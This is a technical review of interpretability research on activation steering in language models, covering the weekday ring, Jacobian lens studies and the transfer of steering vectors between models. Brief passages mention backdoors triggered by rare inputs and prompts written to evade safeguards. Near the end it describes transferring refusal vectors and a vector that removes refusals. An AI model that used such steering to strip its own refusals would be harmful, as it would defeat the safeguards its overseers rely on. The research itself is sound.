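These tasks are unusually favourable because the model's next word is the concept that the curve represents. Wurgaft and colleagues note that they have not tested concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which affect whole replies. The experiment also differs from ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to many activations. Here both routes begin and end at averages of natural activations and differ only in the path between them.

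### A ring or seven spokes

A smooth curve can be fitted through seven averages even if the model doesn't use the parts of the curve between them. In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model uses those parts for the days of the week, and concluded that it has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

They built the ring in the same way but steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, in sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." When they moved the activation at the day's name around the ring in equal steps, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. This contrast grew from layer to layer, as it does for activation plateaus. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed more smoothly.

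They also measured how much a tiny change at layer 2 moves the activation at layer 28, both on the ring and throughout the area around it. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and these low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The pattern was clear, but the differences were mostly small. Averaged over all directions, sensitivity in Llama was only 12% higher between days than at them, though for changes along the ring it was 3.7 times as high. When the team excluded the names of days from the output, the effect shrank, but the seven peaks between days remained.

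If positions between days on the ring had meaning, some inputs should produce activations there. Late on Monday, for example, might lie between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that combined a day with an hour, and found that 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, the hour shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted activations about as much as the hour did. In prompts where the model had to predict an hour, steering halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. Steering equally far in a direction that separates late from early, but leaves the ring, changed it by one to two hours.

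Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days did not produce activations in the gaps between spokes either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations stayed close to the spoke of one day or the other and moved towards the centre as the uncertainty grew. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. Ordinary text can therefore produce activations well inside the ring, provided that they lie on a spoke.

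The days were less clearly separated in web text. In about 33,000 excerpts ending in the name of a day, activations for the same day were scattered over a typical distance of 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Most of this scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. When the team put each of the seven days after the same words and subtracted the shared shift, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters appeared. Whether an activation between two days counts as unnatural may therefore depend on whether one holds the preceding words fixed. At least in this plane, an activation that never occurs after one set of words could match one that occurs after another.

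These results do not contradict Wurgaft and colleagues' measurements. Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same questions and found that the response changed in steps when they steered at the day named in the question at layer 2, and smoothly when they steered at the answer's position at layer 28. At layer 2 the model still has to add the days, but by layer 28 it has nearly finished and the activation is close to an output. The smooth response may therefore reflect how the last few layers turn activations into probabilities more than how the model represents days.

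Gupta and colleagues' results change how we should explain the advantage of curves. If natural activations cluster at the days, the curve leaves the natural region between each pair of neighbouring days, just as a straight line does. The curve gives more orderly outputs because it passes through the cluster for each day along the way, so it never gets far from natural activations.

The criticism has limits. Days of the week are a discrete concept, so they may be unusually likely to form separate states, and the team did not test colours or other continuous quantities. They also warn that low sensitivity is not a proven sign that an activation is natural. The evidence from time of day, uncertainty and web text does not assume that it is, so this evidence is the stronger part of their case.

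### Learning the path without labels

Fitting a curve requires knowing the answer to every prompt and whether the answers form a loop. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) needs neither. The researchers trained a small network to convert activations into codes, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's outputs. They then looked for the path between two activations that is shortest when measured by these codes. The method still needs a list of the possible answers, such as the days of the week.

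They tested it at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same four tasks, alongside straight lines and fitted curves. Lower numbers mean more natural outputs:

| Task (number of answers) | Straight line | Fitted curve | Learned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays (7) | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.009 |
| Months (12) | 0.112 | 0.115 | 0.046 |
| Letters (22) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| Ages (91) | 0.188 | 0.208 | 0.531 |

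The learned path gave much more natural outputs for days and months but less natural ones for letters and ages. More surprisingly, the fitted curve was barely better than the straight line on two tasks and slightly worse on the other two, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues had found it much better on all four.

The weekday results are only weak evidence of a failure to replicate. Both the straight line and the fitted curve made the target day the most probable word in only 29% of pairs, even at the end of the path, and if steering barely moves a model, the route can't make much difference. But for months, both methods made the target the most probable word in every pair, and the curve still had no advantage. The benefit of following a fitted curve therefore seems to depend on the version of the model or on details of the procedure.

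The learned path had a different advantage, because Oozeer and colleagues replaced all 4,096 numbers of the activation when following it, but only a 64-dimensional part when following the line or the curve. They acknowledge that the comparison is unequal. Part of the difference may come from how much of the activation they replaced, and a straight line through the full activation space would be the right control.

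The score also measures only outputs. The learned path could produce natural outputs from unnatural activations, as the steered activation does in case 1 of the ReLU circuit, and Oozeer and colleagues did not report how close the path stayed to natural activations. They did check that the weekday result was not a quirk of the small network. They calculated each direction's effect on the output exactly, by differentiating through the model's last layers, and got almost the same path.

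### Whether a vector has to stay on the manifold

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that an off-manifold vector shows how a network could be made to work rather than how it does work. They compare the network to a computer program containing some code that would run only if someone edited the program's memory. We don't need that code to explain what the program does. The ReLU circuit supports this argument, since u₃ plays no part in how the circuit classifies natural inputs.

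Others reply that a steering vector can be useful whatever pathway it uses. Someone who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests may not care whether the vector reproduces the model's usual way of refusing. An investigator may even be looking for unusual activations. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a rare trigger appears, so someone who studied only activations from ordinary text would probably miss it.

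The boundary of the natural distribution is also hard to draw. People write about new things, and some write strange prompts to get round a model's safeguards. These are real inputs even if nothing in a sample of web text resembles them. One suggested test is to search for a prompt that produces the steered activation, or something close to it. But there are so many possible token strings that the matching prompt might be gibberish, so finding one would prove little.

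Both sides seem right about different uses of steering vectors. Explaining a network's normal behaviour requires evidence from its normal pathways, while controlling its behaviour requires only a vector that works reliably. Dormant changes are a reason to doubt that a vector is reliable, but testing it in varied contexts can reduce that doubt without reference to a manifold.

Moving a vector between models is a use of the second kind, but hidden pathways are a bigger problem for it. Similar training is much less likely to make two models alike in pathways that natural inputs never activate. A vector that works through a hidden pathway in the source model is therefore probably less likely to work in the target, even if it is completely reliable in the source.

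### Two models with the same ring

Two models could place the seven days on the same circle of radius 1 and give the same answers there. The first always answers with the day whose direction from the centre is closest to the activation's. The second does the same, except that it produces nonsense whenever the activation is less than 0.5 from the centre. If natural inputs stay on the circle, we cannot use them to tell these two models apart, just as we could not with the invented models A and B.

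Many steering experiments would not distinguish the two models either. Steering between adjacent days, or between days two apart, never brings the activation within 0.5 of the centre. Steering from Monday to Thursday does, but only at strengths between about 0.27 and 0.73. At α = 0.2 the models agree. At α = 0.5 the first model gives a day and the second gives nonsense. At α = 1 they agree again, because the activation has reached Thursday, which is a natural activation. In this case, steering at α = 1 transfers better than steering at α = 0.5.

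Real models with the same ring do respond differently around it. Gupta and colleagues found the days in calendar order in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, so a comparison of neighbours among the seven averages would probably show strong agreement. They then measured how many times more sensitive each model was between days than at them:

| Direction of a small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
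|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| At right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

Llama and Mistral have the same pattern at different strengths, while GPT-2 XL has a weak version along the ring and almost none in other directions. If we pushed an activation from Monday towards Tuesday along the ring, Mistral's later layers would change little at first and then abruptly, but GPT-2 XL's would change much more steadily.

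## Whether models agree in how sensitive they are to changes in activations

Seven days in three models are a small sample. Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow (2026) made a broader comparison in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They pushed many models towards thousands of different words and checked whether the effects corresponded. Their results are the best evidence so far that models share more than neighbourhoods.

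### The Jacobian

A network responds almost linearly to a small enough change in an activation, so a table of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes the response. The table has a row for each number in the output and a column for each number in the activation, and each entry gives the rate at which that output number changes with that activation number.

Suppose a downstream network turns the activation (h₁, h₂) into the output (h₁², h₁h₂). At the activation (1, 2), the rows of the Jacobian are (2, 0) and (2, 1). Adding (0.1, 0) to the activation should then change the output by about (0.2, 0.2), and the true change is (0.21, 0.2). If we add (1, 0) instead, the predicted change is (2, 2), but the true change is (3, 2). The Jacobian also depends on the starting activation, and at (3, 2) its rows are (6, 0) and (2, 3).

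### Sensitivity to the input

Most comparisons of models' sensitivity concern small changes to the input, such as the pixels of an image. Wang, Siskind and Wang (2024), in *Great Minds Think Alike*, trained image classifiers of many widths from different random starting points. For each test image, they computed the direction in pixel space that raises a class's score fastest. Two classifiers' directions were more alike when either classifier was wider. A narrow classifier's directions were more similar to those of a wide classifier than to those of another narrow one.

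Their explanation is that classifiers with the same type of architecture scatter around a shared average direction, and wide ones scatter less. The similarity between classifiers of two different widths should then be about √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the similarities within each width. For example, if two narrow classifiers have a similarity of 0.04 and two wide ones have a similarity of 0.25, a narrow and a wide one should have a similarity of about 0.10. Averages over 100 training runs did point in nearly the same direction across widths and depths. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that language models largely agree on how strongly each input token influences their outputs, and that they agree more when their next-token predictions are similar.

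Other measures use only the part of the network up to the layer of interest and identify which small changes to the input move that layer's activations furthest. If J is the Jacobian from input to activation, a small input change ε moves the activation by a squared distance of about εᵀJᵀJε. The matrix JᵀJ is called a pullback metric. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compared networks that had learned new internal features during training with networks that had mostly kept their initial ones. The two kinds were very similar by common similarity scores, but not when their pullback metrics were compared. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (2024) also reports that image representations with similar overall geometry can differ strikingly in local sensitivity.

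In *Beyond Activation Alignment*, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026) averaged pullback metrics over many images to compare ordinary classifiers with classifiers of the same architecture trained to resist misleading images. They used the difference in sensitivity to build smooth image distortions that affected the two groups differently, and these also worked on new images and new classifiers. However, comparing sensitivity was slightly less accurate than CKA at matching corresponding layers across separately trained networks (93.8% at best, compared with 94.4%).

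None of these measures isolates the downstream network. The slope from input to output is the product of two Jacobians, one for the layers before the activation and one for the layers after it. This product leaves out the downstream network's sensitivity to directions in which no input change moves the activation. The earlier linear networks both have activations (x, 0), but their downstream weights are (1, 0) and (1, 5). Both outputs change at a rate of 1 as x changes, so their input gradients match, even though steering along (0, 1) affects only the second network. Pullback metrics at the activation also miss this difference because they don't involve the downstream weights.

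### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, isolates the downstream network. It takes the slopes of a model's final activations with respect to its activations at an earlier layer and averages them over many texts and token positions to give a single matrix, J.

A language model scores each possible next word by comparing the final activation with an output vector for that word. If u is the output vector of some word, the lens carries it back to the earlier layer:

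v = Jᵀu

To first order, v is the direction at that layer that most quickly raises the word's score at the same position or later ones. With the rows (2, 0) and (2, 1) from the example above, a word with output vector (1, 0) has v = (2, 0), and a word with output vector (0, 1) has v = (2, 1). A small push δ should raise a word's score by about v · δ, so a push of (0, 0.1) raises the second word's score by 0.1 and leaves the first word's unchanged.

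The angles between these vectors also predict side effects on other words. A push towards "dog" should promote "puppy" more than "carburetor", because the vector for "puppy" points in a more similar direction. Unlike an input gradient, the lens covers every direction in activation space, including those along which natural activations never vary.

However, averaging hides some of what the downstream network does. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians that went into it. They split the lens's response to a direction d of length 1 into three factors:

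‖Jd‖ = a · ρ_τ · ρ_c

Here a is the average size of the response, ρ_τ is the share that remains after averaging over token positions, and ρ_c is the share of that which remains after averaging over contexts. Suppose a push along one direction moves the final activation by 10 units in half of all texts and by 10 units the opposite way in the other half. The average is zero, so the lens does not detect this direction, but it detects a direction that moves the final activation by 3 units the same way every time. Two models could have identical lenses and still differ in all the effects that depend on context.

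### Agreement among 23 language models

Murphy and Brostow computed lens vectors for 1,456 common words in 23 language models from five families, with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. They then measured whether the angles between words matched across models, using a version of CKA that averages zero for unrelated models. The main results are averages over pairs of models from different families:

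| Vectors compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors, first layer | 0.50 |
| Lens vectors, 87% of the way through | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone | 0.64 |
| Late lens vectors with untrained layers | 0.57 |
| Late activations | 0.76 |
| Late lens vectors with shuffled words | 0.002 |

Agreement between late layers is high, but much of it comes from the output vectors. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so even untrained layers pass the output vectors back largely intact. Replacing the trained layers with untrained ones, while keeping each model's output vectors, still gave an agreement of 0.57. The trained layers therefore add about 0.2.

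The increase reflects something the layers learned. When the team removed the part of the similarity that the output vectors explain, agreement on the rest was still 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. Removing word co-occurrence statistics lowered the late-layer score only from 0.78 to 0.72.

The low score at the first layer is below the score for the output vectors alone, so the models look less alike when sensitivity is traced back through the whole network. These results therefore give less support to a steering vector added at an early layer than to one added at a late layer.

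### Carrying vectors across with a rotation

If the angles between word vectors are the same in two models, rotating one model's vectors should line them up with the other's. Suppose "dog", "cat" and "elephant" point at 10°, 30° and 80° in model A, while "dog" and "cat" point at 100° and 120° in model B. Rotating A's vectors by 90° matches "dog" and "cat" to their directions in B, so "elephant" should point at 170° in B.

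Murphy and Brostow fitted such rotations, allowing reflections as well, on 6,000 words. They tested them on 300 words with different stems, in 56 combinations of source and target model from different families. They added each rotated vector to the target model and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. They then did the same with the target's native vector and compared the two patterns of side effects by rank correlation:

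| Map from source to target | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Rotations fitted on mismatched words gave correlations of zero or below. In late layers, the rotated vector made the intended word the most probable next word in 97% to 99.5% of cases, depending on model size. It raised the word's log-probability by 17.6, about as much as the native vector did (17.3).

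These correlations are strong evidence that the map finds the right direction but weaker evidence that the two models respond alike, because they compare two vectors that pass through the same downstream network in the target model. To compare the models themselves, the team steered each of 17 models with its own native vectors and checked whether the same words had the same side effects in different families. According to the supplement, the correlation was only 0.44 to 0.51. A mapped vector can therefore have almost the same effects as the target model's native vector, but rather different side effects from those it had in the source model.

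The agreement was higher, at 0.62 to 0.68, when the team steered with vectors made from each word's average activation instead of lens vectors, possibly because these vectors come from natural activations, where training has done more to make the downstream networks alike. Ordinary steering vectors are also made from averages of activations, so the higher figures may be more relevant. Maps fitted on activations also transferred well, with a side-effect correlation of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for an unrestricted linear map. Similar activations therefore seem to be about as good a basis as similar sensitivity for moving a vector between language models.

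### Why a rotation might be enough

Surprisingly, a rotation works almost as well as an unrestricted map. Two of the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied could compute the same function even if one network's activations were ten times as large as the other's in some directions. The angles between activation vectors would then be arbitrary, and no rotation would align the two networks' activations.

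Murphy and Brostow argue that normalisation, which rescales each activation, removes this freedom in most of the models they studied. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation and then rescale to length 1:

- (1, 0) becomes (2, 0) and then (1, 0).
- (0, 1) stays (0, 1).
- (0.6, 0.8) becomes (1.2, 0.8) and then about (0.83, 0.55).

No linear correction in the next layer's weights can undo this. The first two activations are unchanged, so the correction would have to leave everything unchanged, but the third activation has moved. Murphy and Brostow prove that, with this kind of normalisation, the next layer can undo only a rotation or reflection combined with a uniform change of scale. A model's function therefore fixes the angles between its lens vectors.

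Normalisation makes it meaningful to compare angles across models, but it doesn't explain why the angles match, because it constrains each model separately and two normalised models could still arrange words quite differently. The team shows that two models' lens vectors differ by exactly a rotation and a change of scale if and only if their first-order responses to steering are the same up to scale. Being able to align the vectors with a rotation is therefore another description of this agreement, not a separate cause. The team conjectures that models end up with the same relations between concepts because they learn from the same world, and leaves this for future work.

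In an experiment with image classifiers, replacing normalisation with a different operation did not make rotations perform worse relative to unrestricted maps. But the replacement also rules out stretching, so the result can't show whether normalisation is responsible for how well rotations perform.

Unrestricted maps seem to do better than rotations mostly because they can also rescale directions. When the team adjusted for how much each model's vectors vary in each direction before fitting a rotation, the late-layer correlation rose from 0.72 to 0.77, close to the unrestricted map's 0.78.

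### Where activations and sensitivity disagree

Language models learn from similar text and do the same task, so they give little indication of whether similar activations imply similar sensitivity. Murphy and Brostow also compared them with image models. For classifiers trained only on images and numbered categories, they matched each category's name to the same word in the language models. They measured neighbourhood agreement over 161 category names, with k = 10 and a correction for chance:

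| Image models compared with language models | Activations | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 19 models trained to classify images | 0.227 | 0.245 |
| 14 self-supervised models | 0.215 | 0.140 |

The self-supervised models, from the DINOv2 and DINOv3 families, learned from images without labels. Their activations agree with those of language models almost as much as the trained classifiers' do, but their sensitivities agree much less. Their sensitivity score of 0.140 is below the 0.174 that the same models scored after the team replaced their trained layers with random ones and refitted the final classifier. Sensitivity agreement also fell as these models got larger. The activation scores alone gave no reason to expect this.

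However, the result depends on the layers that come after the activations. The self-supervised models didn't output categories, so the team trained a single linear layer to turn their activations into category scores. V-JEPA 2, a self-supervised video model, did much better with a classifier that its developer, Meta, had trained with four attention layers. Its sensitivity agreed with that of two other video classifiers as much as theirs agreed with each other, and rotated steering vectors worked in both directions. So learning without labels doesn't prevent agreement in sensitivity. But the video comparison was easier because all three models had learned to sort the same videos into the same categories. The team reports no steering tests for the DINO models, so we don't know how badly transfer would fail.

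The opposite mismatch appeared in Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images. It divides an image into patches and computes an activation for each. For each word, the team averaged the activations over images whose captions mention it. They compared the similarities between these averages with the word similarities in language models and found no detectable match. The correlation was 0.07, below the threshold of 0.12 that shuffled words exceed only 1% of the time. For lens vectors, which trace the model's answers back to the image patches, the correlation was 0.33.

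Lens vectors also transferred better than vectors from activations. With rotations fitted on the same 512 words, adding a lens vector from a language model made Qwen3-VL name a different object in 80% of tests, compared with 41% for vectors from activations. When the team added vectors to one half of an image of two dogs, the model usually reported the new object only in that half.

Part of this gap comes from measuring the activations on captioned photographs, which often show many objects. With clean pictures of single objects and a different set of categories, the figures were 58% and 47%. Still, the 41% result shows that a vector can sometimes transfer even when a similarity score detects no similarity.

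Transfer between language models and the image classifiers was much weaker. A rotated vector from a language model raised the intended category's score, relative to the others, by 3.1 log-odds, or 23% of the native vector's effect. Transfer in the other direction achieved 20%. The scores of closely related categories rose about two-thirds as much as the intended category's, so the vector often represented something like "some kind of dog" more than a particular breed. Unrestricted linear maps did only slightly better, at 27% and 23%.

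### From slopes to long pushes

All these comparisons of sensitivity use slopes at natural activations, which may not describe what happens further away. The invented models A and B have identical Jacobians at every natural activation, so they would have the same lens even though they respond differently to a strong push. The lens does distinguish the two linear networks with weights (1, 0) and (1, 5), so it detects some differences that neighbourhood agreement misses.

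Murphy and Brostow tested large changes to activations in 19 language models by adding native lens vectors as long as a typical activation. The slopes still predicted the order of side effects on other words, with an average correlation of 0.70. If real downstream networks had many hidden thresholds like model B's, this correlation would probably be much lower.

But rank correlation measures only the order of the effects. If every effect levelled off at a tenth of its predicted size, the correlation could still be 1. The tests also measure next-word probabilities for single words at a fixed strength, so they do not show when longer text becomes incoherent or whether the same slopes would predict steering towards something like sycophancy.

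In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason why the average Jacobian works over such distances. They show that if activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian is the best linear fit to the downstream network over those activations, so it describes the broad trend as well as the response to very small changes. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian because a few values are vastly larger than the rest.

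The earlier plateau example shows why the spread of natural activations matters. A layer that changes t to 3t² − 2t³ has a slope of 0 at t = 0 and t = 1, and of 1.5 halfway between them. Averaged evenly from 0 to 1, the slope is 1, which equals the total rise. If natural activations occurred only at the two ends, the average would be 0, even though the output still rises by 1. Averaged slopes can therefore be informative about a long push when natural activations lie along its path, but misleading when it crosses a region that has none.

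Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B the errors of the linear approximation were larger in earlier layers. Plateaus are also strongest when a push passes through many later layers, so slopes are least likely to predict the effect of a long push when steering is applied early in the model.

Even when slopes identify a good direction, they don't give the right strength. In Qwen3-VL, Murphy and Brostow compared a rotation with an unrestricted linear map at several strengths. With pushes 5% as long as a typical patch activation, the model named the new object in 85% of tests with the unrestricted map and 72% with the rotation. At 8%, the rotation reached 87% and the unrestricted map did worse than at 5%, so which map did better depended on the strength. Murphy and Brostow had to find the best strength for each map by steering with other pairs of objects.

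## What happens when steering vectors are moved between models

Murphy and Brostow moved vectors for single words. Other researchers have tried to move vectors for broader behaviours, such as refusing a request, telling the truth or replying in French, usually with a linear map fitted to ordinary activations. Their results range from full success to no more effect than a random vector, and much of the difference is due to which texts they used to fit the map.

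### Two rules for moving a vector

A transfer map from a source model A to a target model B usually consists of a matrix M and a constant offset b such that, on the same texts,

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

If steering moves A's activation from h_A to h_A + δ, the map predicts that B's activation moves by

M(h_A + δ) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mδ

The map's offset cancels, so a steering vector δ becomes Mδ in the other model. This assumes the map still holds at h_A + δ, even when no natural input produces that activation.

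A probe needs a different rule. A linear probe w gives an activation the score w · h, so using A's probe in B means translating B's activations back into A's. With a reverse map h_A ≈ N h_B + c, the score becomes

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

The probe for B is therefore Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The last term only shifts every score by the same amount.

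Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but doubles the second. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 2), because the same change is twice as large in B's second number. The probe (1, 1), which adds the two numbers, becomes (1, 0.5), because B's second number is twice as large. If A's activation is (3, 1), the probe gives a score of 4. B's activation is then (3, 2), and the probe (1, 0.5) also gives 4. Using (1, 2) as the probe would give 7. The rules for moving steering vectors and probes give the same vector when M is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

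Bello and colleagues add the offset to the steering vector, so v becomes Av + p, where A is the matrix and p is the offset. This is correct for an activation, but a steering vector is a difference between activations, so the offset cancels. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) leave it out in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*.

Adding p shifts every transferred vector identically, whatever concept it represents, and turns a vector of zeros into p. Suppose A leaves vectors unchanged and p = (0, 3). Then (1, 0) becomes (1, 3) and (−1, 0) becomes (−1, 3). The results should still point in opposite directions, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. The harm depends on how long p is compared with Av. Bello and colleagues' vectors did steer the target model, so p probably didn't outweigh Av.

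### Directions that the map cannot carry

Researchers often fit M by ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + λ‖M‖²

The first term is the prediction error over all the texts. The second penalises large entries in M, and λ sets its weight.

In the earlier example where all natural activations are (x, 0), ridge regression sends (0, 1) to zero, because non-zero entries in the second column of M would increase the penalty without reducing the prediction error. The zero results from a lack of data and doesn't mean that the target model ignores the corresponding direction. A map fitted on natural activations therefore gives no information about the part of a vector that lies outside the space those activations span.

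Ridge regression shrinks a vector's component along any direction in which the activations vary, instead of erasing it. Suppose the activations vary independently along each axis and B's activations are identical to A's. If s is the sum of squared deviations from the mean along one axis, ridge regression multiplies any push along that axis by s/(s + λ). With a ridge penalty of λ = 1, this factor is 99% for s = 100, 50% for s = 1 and 1% for s = 0.01. A steering vector (1, 1) whose axes have s = 100 and s = 0.01 therefore becomes about (0.99, 0.01). This turns it by 44 degrees, and scaling it up does not restore its original direction.

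Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, turn this into a coverage score, c, which is the length of the source vector after this shrinkage divided by its original length. In the example, c is 0.70. They prove that if the two models' activations correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected transferred vector and the native one satisfies

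sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

Here κ is at least 1 and depends on how much the true correspondence stretches this vector compared with others. When c is close to 1 and κ is not too large, the transferred vector must be close to the native one. Computing c does not require steering either model.

Steering can leave the manifold even when coverage is high. Activations that lie on a circle, like those for the days of the week, vary in every direction within the circle's plane, so ridge regression can accurately map any vector in that plane. But even a perfect map doesn't show how the target model's later layers respond near the circle's empty centre.

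### Probes and steering vectors at a fixed side effect

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors. The models come from three families and give six ordered pairs. The concepts were truthfulness, from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, from Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. They fitted the maps between models on 12,800 Wikipedia texts unrelated to either concept.

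A transferred vector might look better than a native one simply because it disrupts the model more. To prevent this, they compared vectors at a fixed side effect, measured on 200 neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p)

where p₀ and p are the model's next-token probabilities without and with steering. For each target model and concept, they set a budget for K, equal to the side effect of the native vector at a modest strength. They steered with each vector at six strengths and estimated its effect at exactly that budget.

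For small pushes, K grows with the square of the strength, so the estimate interpolates linearly in √K. Suppose the budget is K = 0.0025, and a transferred vector has an effect of 0.30 at K = 0.0016 and 0.50 at K = 0.0064. The budget's square root is 0.05 and those of the two measurements are 0.04 and 0.08, so the budget lies a quarter of the way from the first measurement to the second, and the estimated effect is 0.35. If the native vector's effect at the same budget is 0.50, the transferred vector has 70% of the native vector's effect.

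Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance performance, while transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the native vector's effect. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

The evidence for that pattern is limited. Sadeghi and Becker had decided in advance to count 80% or more as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak sharing. By these criteria, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering result fell between the two thresholds. One case showed strong sharing for the probe and weak sharing for steering, and two showed strong sharing for both. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so an oddity in any one model would affect eight of them.

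Part of the gap comes from how the probes were scored. The native probes ranked a random example with the concept above one without it 96% to 98% of the time. This is so close to perfect that a probe can get noticeably worse while losing little of its score. On d′, which measures how far apart a probe places the two groups, transferred probes kept only 65% to 79% of the separation. Probes still kept more than steering did in nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness. A third concept, whether the model can answer a question, showed a similar gap. Transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their performance, while vectors that make a model admit ignorance kept 30% to 79% of their effect.

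The maps may cause some of the loss in steering. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on texts about the concepts. So Sadeghi and Becker can't tell how much of the loss comes from a real difference between the models.

The choice of rule mattered in these results. Steering vectors from Gemma kept 62% to 81% of their native effect when moved forward by M, but between −13% and 7% when moved by the rule for probes. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors kept at most 17%.

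A transferred vector can also work without resembling the native one. The two sentiment vectors moved into Gemma had cosine similarities of −0.17 and −0.02 to Gemma's own vector, yet they had 72% and 70% of its effect. Most of Gemma's native vector seems to lie in directions that have little effect on sentiment, so a vector can differ from it almost completely and still contain the part that changes sentiment.

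The KL divergence budgets were very small (0.0013 to 0.0028 nats), so all these comparisons used gentle steering. Differences between models that appear only under strong steering would not show up.

### What the map was fitted on

Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the choice of texts explains such losses. They used 11 models from five families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and moved a refusal vector between them. A successful vector made the target model refuse harmless requests, such as naming three jobs in computer programming. For each target, they used the lowest tested steering strength that let its native vector make it refuse at least half of these requests.

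| Texts used to fit the map | Coverage | Share of native effect |
|---|---|---|
| 600 school maths problems | 0.46 | 2% |
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 0.88 | 54% |
| The same, plus requests from other datasets | 0.96 | 88% |
| The same questions, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests | 0.97 | 102% |
| The same questions, plus 256 of each | 0.995 | 102% |

Random vectors recovered at most 1%, so the effect was specific to refusal. Across all maps and pairs, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when coverage was below 0.8. This fits the ridge argument well, since the map transferred the vector only after training on activations that varied in the relevant directions.

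But part of this success comes from how the map is fitted. A map fitted on harmful and harmless requests captures how the target's activations differ between the two, and that difference is the target's native vector. The transferred vector is therefore close to a native vector computed indirectly. Armstrong and colleagues found that a vector built directly in the target from the same 32 requests had 97% of the full native effect, and they acknowledge that moving a refusal vector saves no work. The 54% achieved with ordinary questions may be better evidence that the models have something in common, because those questions contain much less information about refusal.

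The match with the native vector was also less complete at high strengths. The table shows how often the targets refused harmless requests at different strengths, relative to typical activation length, on average over ten models:

| Strength | Native vector | Transferred, map with relevant requests | Transferred, ordinary questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 66% | 67% | 45% |
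| 0.8 | 88% | 80% | 62% |
| 1.2 | 74% | 67% | 53% |

The native vector and the better transferred one give almost identical results up to 0.4 and then diverge. Some of this gap arises because Armstrong and colleagues scaled activations to length 1 before fitting the maps. Native vectors built from scaled activations also fell slightly short of the usual native ones over the full range.

These results make it more likely that Sadeghi and Becker's losses came from maps fitted on too little data involving the concepts. They do not support a general rule that probes transfer better. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, a direction used to pick correct answers kept 77% of its benefit on TruthfulQA but only 16% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Adding unlabelled candidate answers to the map's data raised these figures to 98% and 88%. Armstrong and colleagues moved these directions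 between models with the forward rule, which may not be the best rule for probes.

### Transfer within a family and between families

Some of the clearest successes involve two sizes of the same model. Bello and colleagues moved a vector that removes refusals between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, in both directions. On average, the moved vector changed the harmlessness of replies about as much as the receiving model's own vector did, though each point on their response curves averages only 15 replies.

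Bello and colleagues also steered the larger model on 13 multiple-choice tasks and compared its answers under transferred and native vectors. The average correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, but these are weaker evidence than they look. The team calculated each correlation across questions at a fixed steering strength, and the model's answers already vary between questions without steering, so two vectors that did nothing would give a correlation of 1. The comparison of whole response curves for refusal is more convincing.

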